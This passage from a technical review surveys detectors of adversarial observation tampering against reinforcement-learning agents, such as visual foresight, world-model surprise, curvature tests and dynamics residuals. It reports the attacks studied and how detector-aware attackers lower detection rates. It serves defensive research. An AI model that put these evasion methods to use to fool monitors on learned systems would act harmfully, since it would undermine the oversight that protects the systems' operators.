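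Atari games suit this method because they contain little randomness. Suppose a game had an enemy that appeared on the left or the right with equal probability. A model trained to minimise squared error would predict the average of the two pictures, with a half-faded enemy on each side. When the enemy appears on the left, the policy favours dodging right on the real frame, but on the predicted frame it may favour neither direction. If so, the detector raises a false alarm, and action suggestion makes the agent choose its action from a picture of an impossible scene. Lin and colleagues accept that their method suits simulators and controlled settings such as indoor robotics, and would be difficult to extend to the open world.

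### Perturbations that stay the same from frame to frame

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) rebuilt the visual foresight detector for DQN agents in Pong and Freeway. They tested it against FGSM and against universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that an attacker computes in advance and adds to whatever the agent sees. Universal perturbations are more practical than FGSM in a live game because the attacker only has to add the pattern to each new frame, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds. FGSM computes a new perturbation for each stack of four frames, so the attacker has to rewrite frames already in the agent's memory.

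The table shows average scores over ten episodes with a budget of 0.01.

| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Universal, a separate pattern for each of the four frames | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| Universal, one pattern for all frames | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
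| Universal, from gradients averaged over many states | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

Visual foresight fully restored the Pong score under FGSM, which supports the original results. It recovered at most about half of the lost Pong points against the universal perturbations, and none against the averaged-gradient attack. That attack also reduced the defended agent's Freeway score to zero with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Tekgul and Marchal chose the alarm threshold to give the best detection and recovery, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures.

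More likely, the predictor carries the perturbation forward, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. Most of an Atari screen does not move, and a good predictor learns to copy the still parts from one frame to the next. A fixed pattern looks like part of the background. If it reappears in the predicted frame, the policy makes the same mistake on both frames and the distance stays small. The agent also sees four frames at once, and predicting only the newest leaves the perturbation in the other three.

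None of these attackers knew about the detector. So even a static attacker using certain kinds of perturbation can violate the assumption that tampered history does little harm.

### Can an attacker fool the predictor as well?

Lin and colleagues described defence against adaptive attackers as an open problem, but gave two reasons for optimism. The agent keeps earlier frames in its memory, so an attacker at step $t$ can no longer change them. To mislead the predictor, the attacker would have to start tampering at step $t-m$, which would make the attack easier to notice. The attacker could also try to craft frames that make the predictor output an adversarial example for the policy, but Lin and colleagues knew of no frame predictor that could produce adversarial examples for another network.

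The detector responds only when the policy acts differently on the two frames, so extra tampering doesn't necessarily trigger it, as the first reason assumes it would. An attacker could perturb earlier frames to distort the coming prediction without changing the current action. An attacker who already tampers with every frame, as in the universal attacks, needs no extra steps.

The second reason overstates what the attacker has to do. The predicted frame can mislead the policy without containing a subtle adversarial pattern. If it shows the ball a little too low, the policy may choose the same wrong action as on the tampered frame, and the distance will be close to zero. Both networks are differentiable, so an attacker who has their weights can compute gradients through the predictor and the policy together. Nobody had demonstrated this by 2017, but that was weak evidence that it was hard.

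Research on world models has since made the concern more concrete. A world model is a dynamics model that an agent uses for planning or for training its policy. Many current ones encode an image as a short vector, called a latent state, and predict the next vector instead of the next image. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attack these models with small image perturbations. Their "state hallucination" attack makes the encoder produce the latent state of a different scene, so every later prediction starts from the wrong state. Their "dynamic shift" attack makes the model predict the result of a different action, for example by treating "stop" as "speed up". They demonstrated such attacks on four families of world models, with full access to the models' weights.

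They also prove that a better predictor cannot by itself solve the problem. If the encoder maps observations of two different scenes to the same latent state, the predictor receives the same input and must make the same prediction for both, even if the scenes should develop differently. In their experiments, training the encoder to resist perturbations made the models significantly more robust.

Benchmarks have begun to include this kind of attack. *ARB4WM* (2026) compares four agents based on Dreamer, a widely used world-model design, and covers attacks on their latent states and on the consistency of their predicted dynamics. *WMAttack* (2026) automates the search for strong attacks. It is motivated by the concern that a distorted latent state causes errors that compound over later steps.

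### Surprise in world models

An agent with a world model already contains a predictor, so it needs no separate network to check its observations. In a Dreamer agent, a vector $h_t$ summarises past observations and actions. The model makes one estimate of the latent state $z_t$ from this history alone and another after it has also seen the current image $x_t$. The KL divergence between the two is called surprise:

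$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big]$$

Surprise measures any unexpected change in the latent state, whether or not it affects the agent's action. It can therefore reveal tampering that visual foresight misses, but harmless changes can also raise it.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, propose a way to use surprise without a hand-tuned threshold. They raise an alarm when it exceeds

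$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)\big]$$

where $h_0$ is an empty history. This difference shows how much the current image improves the estimate of a model that remembers nothing. An image unlike those in training improves the estimate less, which lowers the threshold, and it usually raises the surprise as well.

In four Atari games, this test had a false positive rate of at most 1%, compared with 17% to 43% for an earlier method that used an ensemble of predictors. Its AUC, the probability that an abnormal step receives a higher score than a normal one, was above 0.98 when cars in Freeway became invisible, changed colour or froze, but only 0.71 for a variant of Boxing called OneArm. Guessing would give 0.5. The test took an average of 53 steps to flag OneArm. These were all lasting changes to the game, and the experiments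 included no adversarial perturbations.

Genuine but unfamiliar views also caused false alarms. In a small grid world, the agent had always walked through a door from the same side, and the detector flagged the view from the other side as a change in the environment. Its accuracy in that test was 49%, and it rose to 91% when the group trained the agent from both sides.

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) reports that prediction errors from DreamerV3, a later version of the same design, revealed most changes to the environment, but some changes were indistinguishable from noise. Local changes tended to produce concentrated errors, while global ones often produced small errors spread over many variables. An $L_\infty$ perturbation is a small global change in pixel space, so averaging the error over all pixels is a poor way to detect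 it.

World models can also provide a replacement for a rejected observation, much like action suggestion. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated driving and robot navigation with DreamerV3 and with Cosmos, a world model with a very different design. For an agent with one sensor, the model tries to reconstruct the current image without using history. If the error is too large, the agent rejects the image and acts on the latent state it had predicted. With several sensors, the agent looks for a combination of inputs that minimises surprise and ignores the others. The method preserved performance better than the baselines under glare, occlusion, Gaussian noise and other faults. However, surprise grew with the intensity of the noise, and the group did not test perturbations that an attacker had optimised to be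 small.

### When the false frames agree with each other

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested surprise against optimised perturbations. They attacked LeWorldModel, which chooses actions by searching for a sequence whose predicted outcome matches a picture of the goal. In the main task, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The attacker changes each pixel by at most a few brightness steps out of 255, so that the encoder places the block 17 pixels away from its true position. Changes of up to 4/255 to the camera frames cut the success rate from about 87% to 35%, while random noise of twice that size did no harm.

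LeWorldModel predicts a single latent vector, so surprise here is the distance between the predicted vector and the encoded one. Surprise was tested as a detector on 498 clips, with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate.

| Tampered frames | Budget | Surprise, relative to clean frames | Clips detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 2/255 | 23 times | 100% |
| One frame | 4/255 | 70 times | 100% |
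| One frame | 8/255 | 116 times | 100% |
| All frames | 2/255 | 3.4 times | 44% |
| All frames | 4/255 | 5.4 times | 57% |
| All frames | 8/255 | 5.6 times | 59% |

A single tampered frame makes the block appear to jump 17 pixels and then jump back, which the model does not predict. If every frame shows the block displaced by the same amount, it appears to move normally from one false position to the next, and the remaining surprise comes from imperfections in the forged images. The attacker optimised each image only to match the false latent state, not to reduce surprise, so an adaptive attacker might be harder to detect. An attacker who starts in the middle of an episode would still have to make the block jump once, and the single-frame results suggest that surprise would reveal the jump.

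The attacker can also avoid the check by tampering with the picture of the goal. The world model never predicts that picture, so there is nothing to compare it with. Changing it by 4/255 reduced the success rate to 32%.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* generates each false frame from the frames before it, which makes the sequence more consistent. The attacker sees the true state, knows the victim's policy and defences, and has no norm budget, so the false frame can differ greatly from the true one. The attack, SHIFT, has two versions. SHIFT-O continues the true history but changes something important, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues the false history the victim has already seen, for example by showing a car that it has passed the crossing when it is still approaching.

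Both versions of SHIFT were effective against a defence that uses a diffusion model and the observed history to reconstruct the true frame. In Pong, the defended agent scored −14.0 under SHIFT-O and −20.6 under SHIFT-I. In Freeway, it scored 22.0 and 19.2, compared with 34.1 for an ordinary agent that was not under attack. The false frames were also closer to normal than frames altered by PGD, with an autoencoder reconstruction error of about 1.0 compared with 3.5 for PGD at 1/255. That comparison is biased towards SHIFT, because SHIFT uses the same autoencoder to make its images more realistic.

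A frame predictor might still catch either version. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames contradicts the history, which is the kind of inconsistency visual foresight is meant to detect in SHIFT-O. SHIFT-I avoids sudden changes, but it ignores the victim's most recent action when it generates the next frame, which lets it produce a wider range of misleading frames. If the agent brakes and the next frame shows the car still moving at full speed, a predictor that takes the action into account could flag the mismatch. A single true frame would also expose SHIFT-I, because the false history may have moved far from the real one by then.

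## Can tampering be detected from a single observation?

A frame predictor relies on earlier frames, so an attacker who tampers with them may mislead it. A test that uses only the current observation avoids this problem. It also needs no model of the environment, so it might work where frames are too hard to predict. But it has no history to compare against, so it must find signs of the attack in the observation itself or in the policy's response to it. Most of these tests slightly disturb the observation or the network and measure how much the policy's output changes.

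### Checks borrowed from image classification

Lin and colleagues compared visual foresight with three checks from image classification. For one of these, feature squeezing, they smoothed each frame with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 block, and checked whether the policy's output changed.

The filter can weaken an attack without removing the perturbation. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have a brightness of 0.5, and an attacker raises three of them by 0.003 and lowers the fourth by 0.003. The median is 0.503, so the filter can make the darkened pixel too bright by the same amount. The sign of its error then no longer matches the network's weight for that pixel. Over thousands of pixels, these mismatches can cancel much of the attack's effect. The filter may also blur or erase small objects, such as a ball, which may cause false alarms on clean frames.

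The dropout check disturbs the network instead, by disabling random parts of it. Lin and colleagues trained DQN agents with a dropout probability of 0.2 and left dropout on during play. Increasing the number of passes through the network beyond 20 per frame made little difference. The check takes a lot of computation and requires a policy trained with dropout, so the owner of an existing agent may have to retrain it.

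The autoencoder check does not use the policy. Like a pixel-by-pixel comparison of observed and predicted frames, it can miss a small perturbation hidden by the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction error.

### From random noise to curvature

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen developed two tests specifically for reinforcement learning policies. Both use a cost, the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities and a target distribution $\tau$:

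$$J(s,\tau) = -\sum_a \tau(a)\log\pi(a|s)$$

For an observation $s_0$, the target $\pi^*(\cdot|s_0)$ assigns all probability to the action $a^*$ that the policy ranks highest. The loss is $-\log\pi(a^*|s_0)$, which is low when the policy is confident. It is 0.22 if the policy gives $a^*$ a probability of 0.8, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5.

The simpler, first-order test adds a small amount of Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the observation and measures the change in cost, keeping the same target action:

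$$\mathcal{K}(s_0,\eta) = \log\frac{\pi(a^*|s_0)}{\pi(a^*|s_0+\eta)}$$

If the noise lowers the probability of the preferred action from 0.8 to 0.7, $\mathcal{K}$ is 0.13. If the cost were linear near $s_0$, noise would raise it as often as it lowered it, so $\mathcal{K}$ would average zero for both clean and tampered frames, and only the spread could differ. In the experiments, however, the averages clearly differed, so the cost must curve within the range of the noise. To a second-order approximation, the average of $\mathcal{K}$ is proportional to the sum of the curvatures in all 28,224 input directions, most of which may have little to do with the attack.

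The second-order test looks for downward curvature in a more promising direction. Ideally, it would find the direction in which the cost curves downward most strongly, which is given by the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For an Atari observation this matrix has about 800 million entries, too many to process at every step. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen instead compute the gradient $g$ of the cost at $s_0$ and take one step along its sign:

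$$\eta = \frac{\epsilon}{\|g\|_2}\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

They then measure how far the actual cost differs from a linear prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(s_0,\eta) = J(s_0+\eta) - \big[J(s_0) + g\cdot\eta\big]$$

The target action is the same in every term. Suppose a clean frame has a cost of 0.20, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.30, and the actual cost after the step is 0.35. Then $\mathcal{L} = 0.35 - (0.20 + 0.30) = -0.15$. A tampered frame with the same predicted rise might start at a cost of 0.60 and reach 0.95 after the step, which gives $\mathcal{L} = 0.95 - (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.05$.

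With $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ and $\sigma(\mathcal{L})$ as the mean and standard deviation of this score in clean play, the detector flags a frame if

$$|\mathcal{L}(s_0,\eta) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}| > t\,\sigma(\mathcal{L})$$

where $t$ sets the false positive rate. If clean frames average −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the tampered frame above is four standard deviations from the mean. The first-order test uses the same calibration. Neither test needs examples of attacks, but the mean and standard deviation describe one policy in one game, so another policy needs its own clean run. Each second-order check takes one gradient computation and two policy evaluations.

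### Why an optimised perturbation leaves a trace

An attacker who searches for a nearby frame that triggers the wrong action is minimising a cost. The search is unlikely to settle at a point where the cost curves steeply downward, because a small step would lower it further. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen turn this intuition into a proposition. They model the attacker as minimising

$$f(s) = J(s,\tau) + D(s)$$

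where $\tau$ is now the attacker's target action, and $D$ is a convex function that measures the distance from the true state. They assume that the curvature of $D$ is at most $c$ in every direction. If the attacker reaches a local minimum $s^*$ of $f$, then

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla_s^2 J(s^*,\tau)\big) \ge -c$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. In other words, the cost cannot curve downward more strongly than $D$ curves upward.

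The proof uses the fact that a function cannot curve downward in any direction at a local minimum. Let $v$ be the unit vector in the direction where $J$ has its smallest curvature. The curvature of $f$ along $v$ is the sum of the curvatures of $J$ and $D$, so

$$0 \le v^\top \nabla_s^2 f(s^*)\,v = \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla_s^2 J(s^*,\tau)\big) + v^\top \nabla_s^2 D(s^*)\,v \le \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla_s^2 J(s^*,\tau)\big) + c$$

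Moving $c$ to the other side gives the result. If the attack succeeds, the target $\tau$ is also the policy's highest-ranked action on the tampered frame, so the detector examines the same cost that the attacker minimised.

Clean frames have no such limit, because training adjusts the network's weights to suit many states and leaves each state's pixels unchanged. This argument allows strong downward curvature on clean frames but does not prove it exists. The evidence comes from the experiments, where $\mathcal{L}$ was generally negative and tightly clustered on clean frames, and clearly higher on tampered ones.

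Real attacks often violate the assumption that the attacker reaches a local minimum of $f$. FGSM takes only one step, and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves the input towards the nearest decision boundary, minimises a different objective. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that such attacks still behave as predicted because their limits on distance act much like the penalty $D$. This argument is loose for $L_\infty$ attacks. If every pixel is at the edge of its budget, a frame can be the attacker's best option even where the cost curves steeply downward, because the budget prevents any further step.

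The proposition is also only indirectly linked to the measured score. Atari policies usually use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their action scores are piecewise linear functions of the input. Within each linear piece, the cross-entropy cost can only be flat or curve upward, even on a clean frame, so the proposition holds trivially there. A negative $\mathcal{L}$ can arise only if the step crosses from one piece into another. The test therefore measures how the cost bends over a finite distance, and its success may depend on the step size $\epsilon$. The proposition correctly predicts that tampered frames will have higher scores, but the size of the difference is an experimental result.

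### Detection rates in Atari games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested policies trained with DDQN, a refinement of DQN, in River Raid, Road Runner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. Besides attacks described earlier, they used Nesterov momentum, which looks ahead before computing the gradient, and the elastic-net attack, which adds an $L_1$ penalty to Carlini-Wagner so that fewer pixels change.

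The baseline for comparison is an image-classification detector that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published in 2019. It adds noise to the input and estimates how much the odds of one class relative to another change on average. The table shows the lowest and highest true positive rates across the seven games at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Second-order test | First-order test | Odds-ratio test |
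|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4–100% | 41.3–99.0% | 26.4–91.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 91.0–100% | 47.0–99.1% | 49.9–92.9% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5–100% | 57.4–99.7% | 51.7–92.5% |
| DeepFool | 86.0–99.6% | 26.8–93.6% | 23.4–61.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.3–98.8% | 11.9–78.5% | 0.4–11.8% |
| Elastic net | 68.7–94.3% | 21.2–74.3% | 1.4–21.0% |

The second-order test had the highest detection rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. The first-order test was slightly better in the other two, which were Nesterov momentum in Alien and in Seaquest. Against Carlini-Wagner in Seaquest, the odds-ratio test flagged 0.4% of the tampered frames, less than the 1% of clean frames it flagged by mistake.

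The proposition fits Carlini-Wagner better than FGSM, because Carlini-Wagner explicitly minimises a loss plus a distance. Yet Carlini-Wagner perturbations were much harder to detect, possibly because of how the attack weights success against distance. If success has weight $w$ relative to squared distance, the bound $c$ is $2/w$. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change tends to use a small $w$, which allows more downward curvature and gives the detector a weaker signal.

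These results do not show whether the curvature test is better than visual foresight or feature squeezing. Lin and colleagues reported precision and recall only for successful attacks, and they used different agents and mostly different games from Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, who did not test any of the detectors from the earlier study.

### When the attacker knows the test

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tested attacks designed to evade their detector. They began with feature matching, which Tramèr and colleagues had used in 2020 to break the odds-ratio test. The attacker tries to make the policy's raw outputs on the tampered frame match its outputs on a clean frame where the policy prefers a different action. With up to 1,000 PGD iterations, the attack reduced the odds-ratio test's true positive rate to between 0.6% and 1.6%. The curvature test still detected at least 86% of the tampered frames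 in each of the six games. Matching the outputs at one point does not control how they change nearby, which is what the curvature test measures.

A more effective attack added the detector's own score to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{s'}\ c\cdot J(s') + \|s'-s\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(s')$$

Here $c$ weights the attack's success, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on evasion. The score contains a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used up to 30,000 iterations and searched over the learning rate, the required confidence and $\lambda$. A fully differentiable attack that left out the sign function performed significantly worse.

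The table gives the curvature test's true positive rates, again at a 1% false positive rate.

| Game | Ordinary Carlini-Wagner | Feature matching | Detector-aware Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 91.0% | 88.2% | 65.0% |
| Road Runner | 98.8% | 86.3% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 95.5% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 98.8% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | not reported | 71.2% |
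| Robotank | 71.3% | 89.8% | 65.7% |

When the attacker knew the detector, the true positive rate was an average of 23 percentage points lower than against ordinary Carlini-Wagner, and 50 points lower in Alien. Even so, a detection rate of 38% per frame could expose an attacker who has to tamper repeatedly. If detections were independent, ten tampered frames would all go undetected less than 1% of the time, though similar frames may well go undetected together. The first-order test did worse, with true positive rates between 10% and 62% against an attack that averaged its score over 50 noise samples.

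Perturbations that were harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only settings in which the attack lost at most 10% of its impact on the policy's performance, so the rates in the table apply only to attacks that do almost full damage. In Pong, an attack can lower the score from 21 to −21, so one that lost half its effect would still bring the score down to 0. The results do not show how often the detector would catch such an attack.

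The attack objective also differs from the detector's rule, because the attack minimises $\mathcal{L}$ while the detector flags scores too far from the clean average in either direction. An attack that penalised distance from that average would match the rule more closely and might lower the detection rates further.

An attacker can also avoid optimising against the policy. An earlier paper by Korkmaz, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), found that changes chosen independently of the policy did more damage than optimised perturbations while staying closer to the original image on a measure of perceptual similarity. An attacker who brightens the whole screen, for example, has not searched for a local minimum, so the proposition does not apply to the curvature there.

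### Detectors trained on attacks

Some detectors learn from examples of tampering. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two such detectors for a simulated drone that steers around obstacles using depth images, its distance to the goal and its bearing. BIM attacks on the depth images, each lasting five steps, reduced the share of completed courses from 97% to 35%. The attack may not account for the whole drop, because the drone achieved 97% with help from an artificial force that repelled it from obstacles, and the researchers switched this force off for the attacked flights. Without the force, the drone completed 80% of courses when it wasn't attacked.

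The detectors examine Shapley values, which divide a network's output among its inputs according to their contributions. Suppose the drone would turn at 10 degrees per second given only the depth image, 4 given only the bearing, 20 given both, and 0 given neither. Adding the image increases the turning rate by 10 without the bearing and by 16 with it, so the image's Shapley value is the average, 13. The bearing's value is 7, and the two values add up to 20. Hickling and colleagues expected an attack to change which parts of the image influenced the drone's decision, even when the image looked almost the same.

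The first detector, a convolutional network, used the Shapley values of every pixel in five successive depth images. It classified 80% of observations correctly, but computing the values took at least 13 seconds per step, far too slow for a drone in flight. The second detector, an LSTM, used 48 Shapley values from a hidden layer at each of ten steps. It was about 90% accurate, and computing the values took only 0.019 seconds per step. Because both detectors use several steps, neither result shows whether tampering can be detected from a single observation. The LSTM also had more training data, so its longer history may not explain all of the improvement.

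These accuracies are hard to compare with the curvature results. The convolutional detector was tested on 1,000 clean and 1,000 tampered observations, and its accuracy combines false alarms and missed attacks. If the LSTM's errors were split evenly between the two in a similar test, it would flag one clean observation in ten, and Hickling and colleagues' procedure stops the drone at the first alarm. But they counted an attacked observation as a positive even when the attack barely changed the steering, and they suggest that these weak attacks may explain many of the convolutional detector's errors.

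Both detectors were trained on BIM attacks, and the group did not test them on other kinds of attack. A detector trained this way may recognise perturbations from one algorithm but miss those from another. The curvature test avoids this dependence because it is calibrated only on clean play.

### Earlier and later work

Lin and colleagues investigated the detection of adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using visual foresight and the three single-image checks. Hickling and colleagues published their detectors in 2022, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* cites another 2022 paper that combined detection with denoising. This earlier work contradicts Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's description of their method as the first to investigate such detection, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that their method was the first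 to detect attacks through the local curvature of the policy's cost function.

The curvature test has received little independent scrutiny. The survey by Schott and colleagues, which cites work as recent as 2026, names only three detection methods for reinforcement learning: visual foresight, Hickling and colleagues' detectors, and the curvature test. Its discussion of them mentions no replications.

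More recent attacks have made detection from single observations harder. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to generate each perturbation based on the previous ones. They tested two detectors on 1,000 tampered observations from each attack in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. One detector, EPS-AD, measures how far an observation's statistical score is from the scores of natural samples. The other, Layer Regression, looks for uneven effects across the network's layers.

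Across the three games, the two detectors caught 77% to 87% of FGSM perturbations but only 35% to 47% of those from the new attack. He and colleagues list no false positive rates alongside these figures, which are therefore weak evidence of how useful either detector would be in practice. The comparison still suggests that a detector's success against FGSM is a poor predictor of its success against a learned attacker. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not evaluate the curvature test against this kind of attacker. Their proposition does not guarantee that the test would detect a learned attacker's perturbation, because the attacker produces it in one pass, without searching for a local minimum on each frame.

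## How do detectors for control tasks test consistency over time?

A robot's knee cannot jump from one angle to another between two readings, so a false reading that looks plausible by itself may contradict the readings before it. A test on a single observation cannot detect that contradiction. Control tasks suit checks across time because simulated physics links each observation to the next. A MuJoCo observation contains from 11 numbers for a hopping leg to 376 for a humanoid, so a detector can compare its prediction with the observation number by number, rather than comparing the policy's actions as visual foresight does.

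### The residual

The basic measurement is the residual, the gap between the next observation and the dynamics model's prediction of it:

$$r_{t+1} = x_{t+1} - f(x_t, a_t)$$

On clean data, the residual contains only noise and model error. Suppose an attacker adds an offset $\delta_t$ to each observation. The model then starts its prediction from a false observation, so part of the offset carries over into the prediction. For small offsets, the attack changes the residual by about

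$$\delta_{t+1} - J\delta_t$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the prediction responds to small changes in the observation.

For example, a cart might report its position and velocity 50 times a second. If an attacker adds 0.1 metres to every position reading, the first false reading produces a residual of 0.1 metres. After that, the model starts from the false position and correctly predicts the next false position, so the residual returns to zero. If the attacker instead adds 0.1 metres per second to every velocity reading, the model predicts that the cart will travel 2 millimetres further per step than it does, which produces a tiny residual for as long as the attack lasts.

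An attack that computes a new perturbation at every step, such as FGSM, often changes the offset abruptly and leaves larger residuals. An illusory attack is designed to keep residuals small by using false observations that follow the dynamics so closely that $\delta_{t+1} \approx J\delta_t$.

### Predicting with an ensemble

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector called PEDM on the residual. They trained a policy, recorded it for 50 episodes in the normal environment, and used 45 of these to train five neural networks. Each network takes the current state and action and returns a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every number in the next state. Training minimises

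$$\frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(s_{t+1}-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which penalises a network for large errors, and more heavily if it was confident. The variance represents randomness in the environment. The five networks start from different random weights and train on different random samples of the data, so their disagreements represent gaps in what the data can teach.

To score a transition, the detector samples 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and computes the mean squared difference between each sample and the observed state. The score is the smallest of these differences. Suppose the networks all predict that a cart will be at 1.00 metres with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the observed position is 1.01, at least one sample will almost certainly be very close, and the score will be near zero. If it is 1.10, the nearest sample will typically be around 1.065,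 which gives a score of about 0.0012. The minimum worked better than the mean, the median or the maximum because a normal transition has to match only one of the possible outcomes.

Disagreement among the networks was a poor score on its own, with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.74 across four tasks. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake in unfamiliar situations.

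Their main tests changed the environment itself at a random moment in each episode. They made the robot heavier, pushed it with a constant force, scaled or shifted its actions, or added noise to them. The table shows the AUC for severe changes. The nearest-neighbour method measures how far a transition is from those in the clean data, and the LSTM predicts the next state from a sequence. RIQN is a recurrent predictor that *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) proposed as a baseline for such tasks.

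| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| LSTM, with actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours, with actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

CartPole shows why a detector needs the action as an input. The policy corrected even severe disturbances so well that its reward fell by only 2% and the cart stayed in familiar states. PEDM still detected the disturbances because the actions had unexpected effects. Several other detectors scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, on the milder changes in CartPole and Pusher. Both tasks begin with a short movement into a stable position, and methods that look for rare states gave that normal movement higher anomaly scores than the disturbance.

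For changes of about 1%, PEDM's AUC was between 0.47 and 0.58. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because the policy's reward hardly changed.

None of these tests altered the observations. Haider and colleagues deliberately separate changes in the dynamics from sensor faults, which leave the dynamics unchanged. However, they also tested PEDM on Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, which are closer to tampering.

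| Sensor fault | Lowest and highest AUC across seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sensor shutdown | 0.87–1.00 |
| Calibration failure | 0.89–1.00 |
| Sensor drift | 0.57–1.00 |

Drift was the hardest fault to detect in six of the seven tasks. This fits the residual formula, since a slowly growing offset changes little from one step to the next. Drift also reduced the policy's performance least, with the reward in HalfCheetah falling only from 2,824 to 2,807. An attacker would look for an offset that changes as slowly as drift but does more harm, but this benchmark contains no optimised perturbations.

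PEDM's average result over the faults was better than RIQN's published result in three tasks and worse in four. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce RIQN's published results, so the comparison is uncertain.

An AUC covers every threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. Haider and colleagues tried setting it to the highest score in the five remaining clean episodes. If clean scores were independent, a new one would exceed the highest of $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$. That probability is about 1 in 750 for Pusher and 1 in 5,000 for HalfCheetah, whose episodes are longer. The HalfCheetah threshold was too strict. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60, compared with 0.83 with the average clean score as the threshold.

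*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) combines a learned transition model with conformal prediction, a more principled way to set thresholds. The usual conformal rule ranks a new score $s$ among $n$ clean ones and raises an alarm if

$$\frac{1 + \#\{\text{clean scores} \ge s\}}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If the new score is clean and exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Scores from consecutive steps of an episode usually violate this condition. The rule also does not limit how many tampered transitions the detector misses, because their scores can fall anywhere in the ranking.

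### Adding up small excesses

A detector that judges each step separately wastes weak evidence that persists, such as the cart's 2-millimetre residual. The cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control, adds this evidence up. It first converts each score to $z_t$, the number of standard deviations above the clean average. It then keeps a running total:

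$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Subtracting the allowance $k$ at every step tends to keep the total near zero on clean data. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit $h$.

With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, suppose an attack raises the average score by one standard deviation. The total then grows by an average of 0.5 per step and reaches the limit after about eight steps. One possible run looks like this:

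| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $z_t$ | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Total $S_t$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

No single score here is unusual. If the scores were normally distributed, about 3.6% of clean steps would score at least 1.8, the highest score here.

A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. For independent, normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, a standard approximation gives the average number of steps before an alarm as

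$$\frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \mu - k, \quad b = h + 1.166$$

The table uses this formula with an allowance of 0.5. The last column gives the delay for a rule that tests each step separately and has the same false alarm rate.

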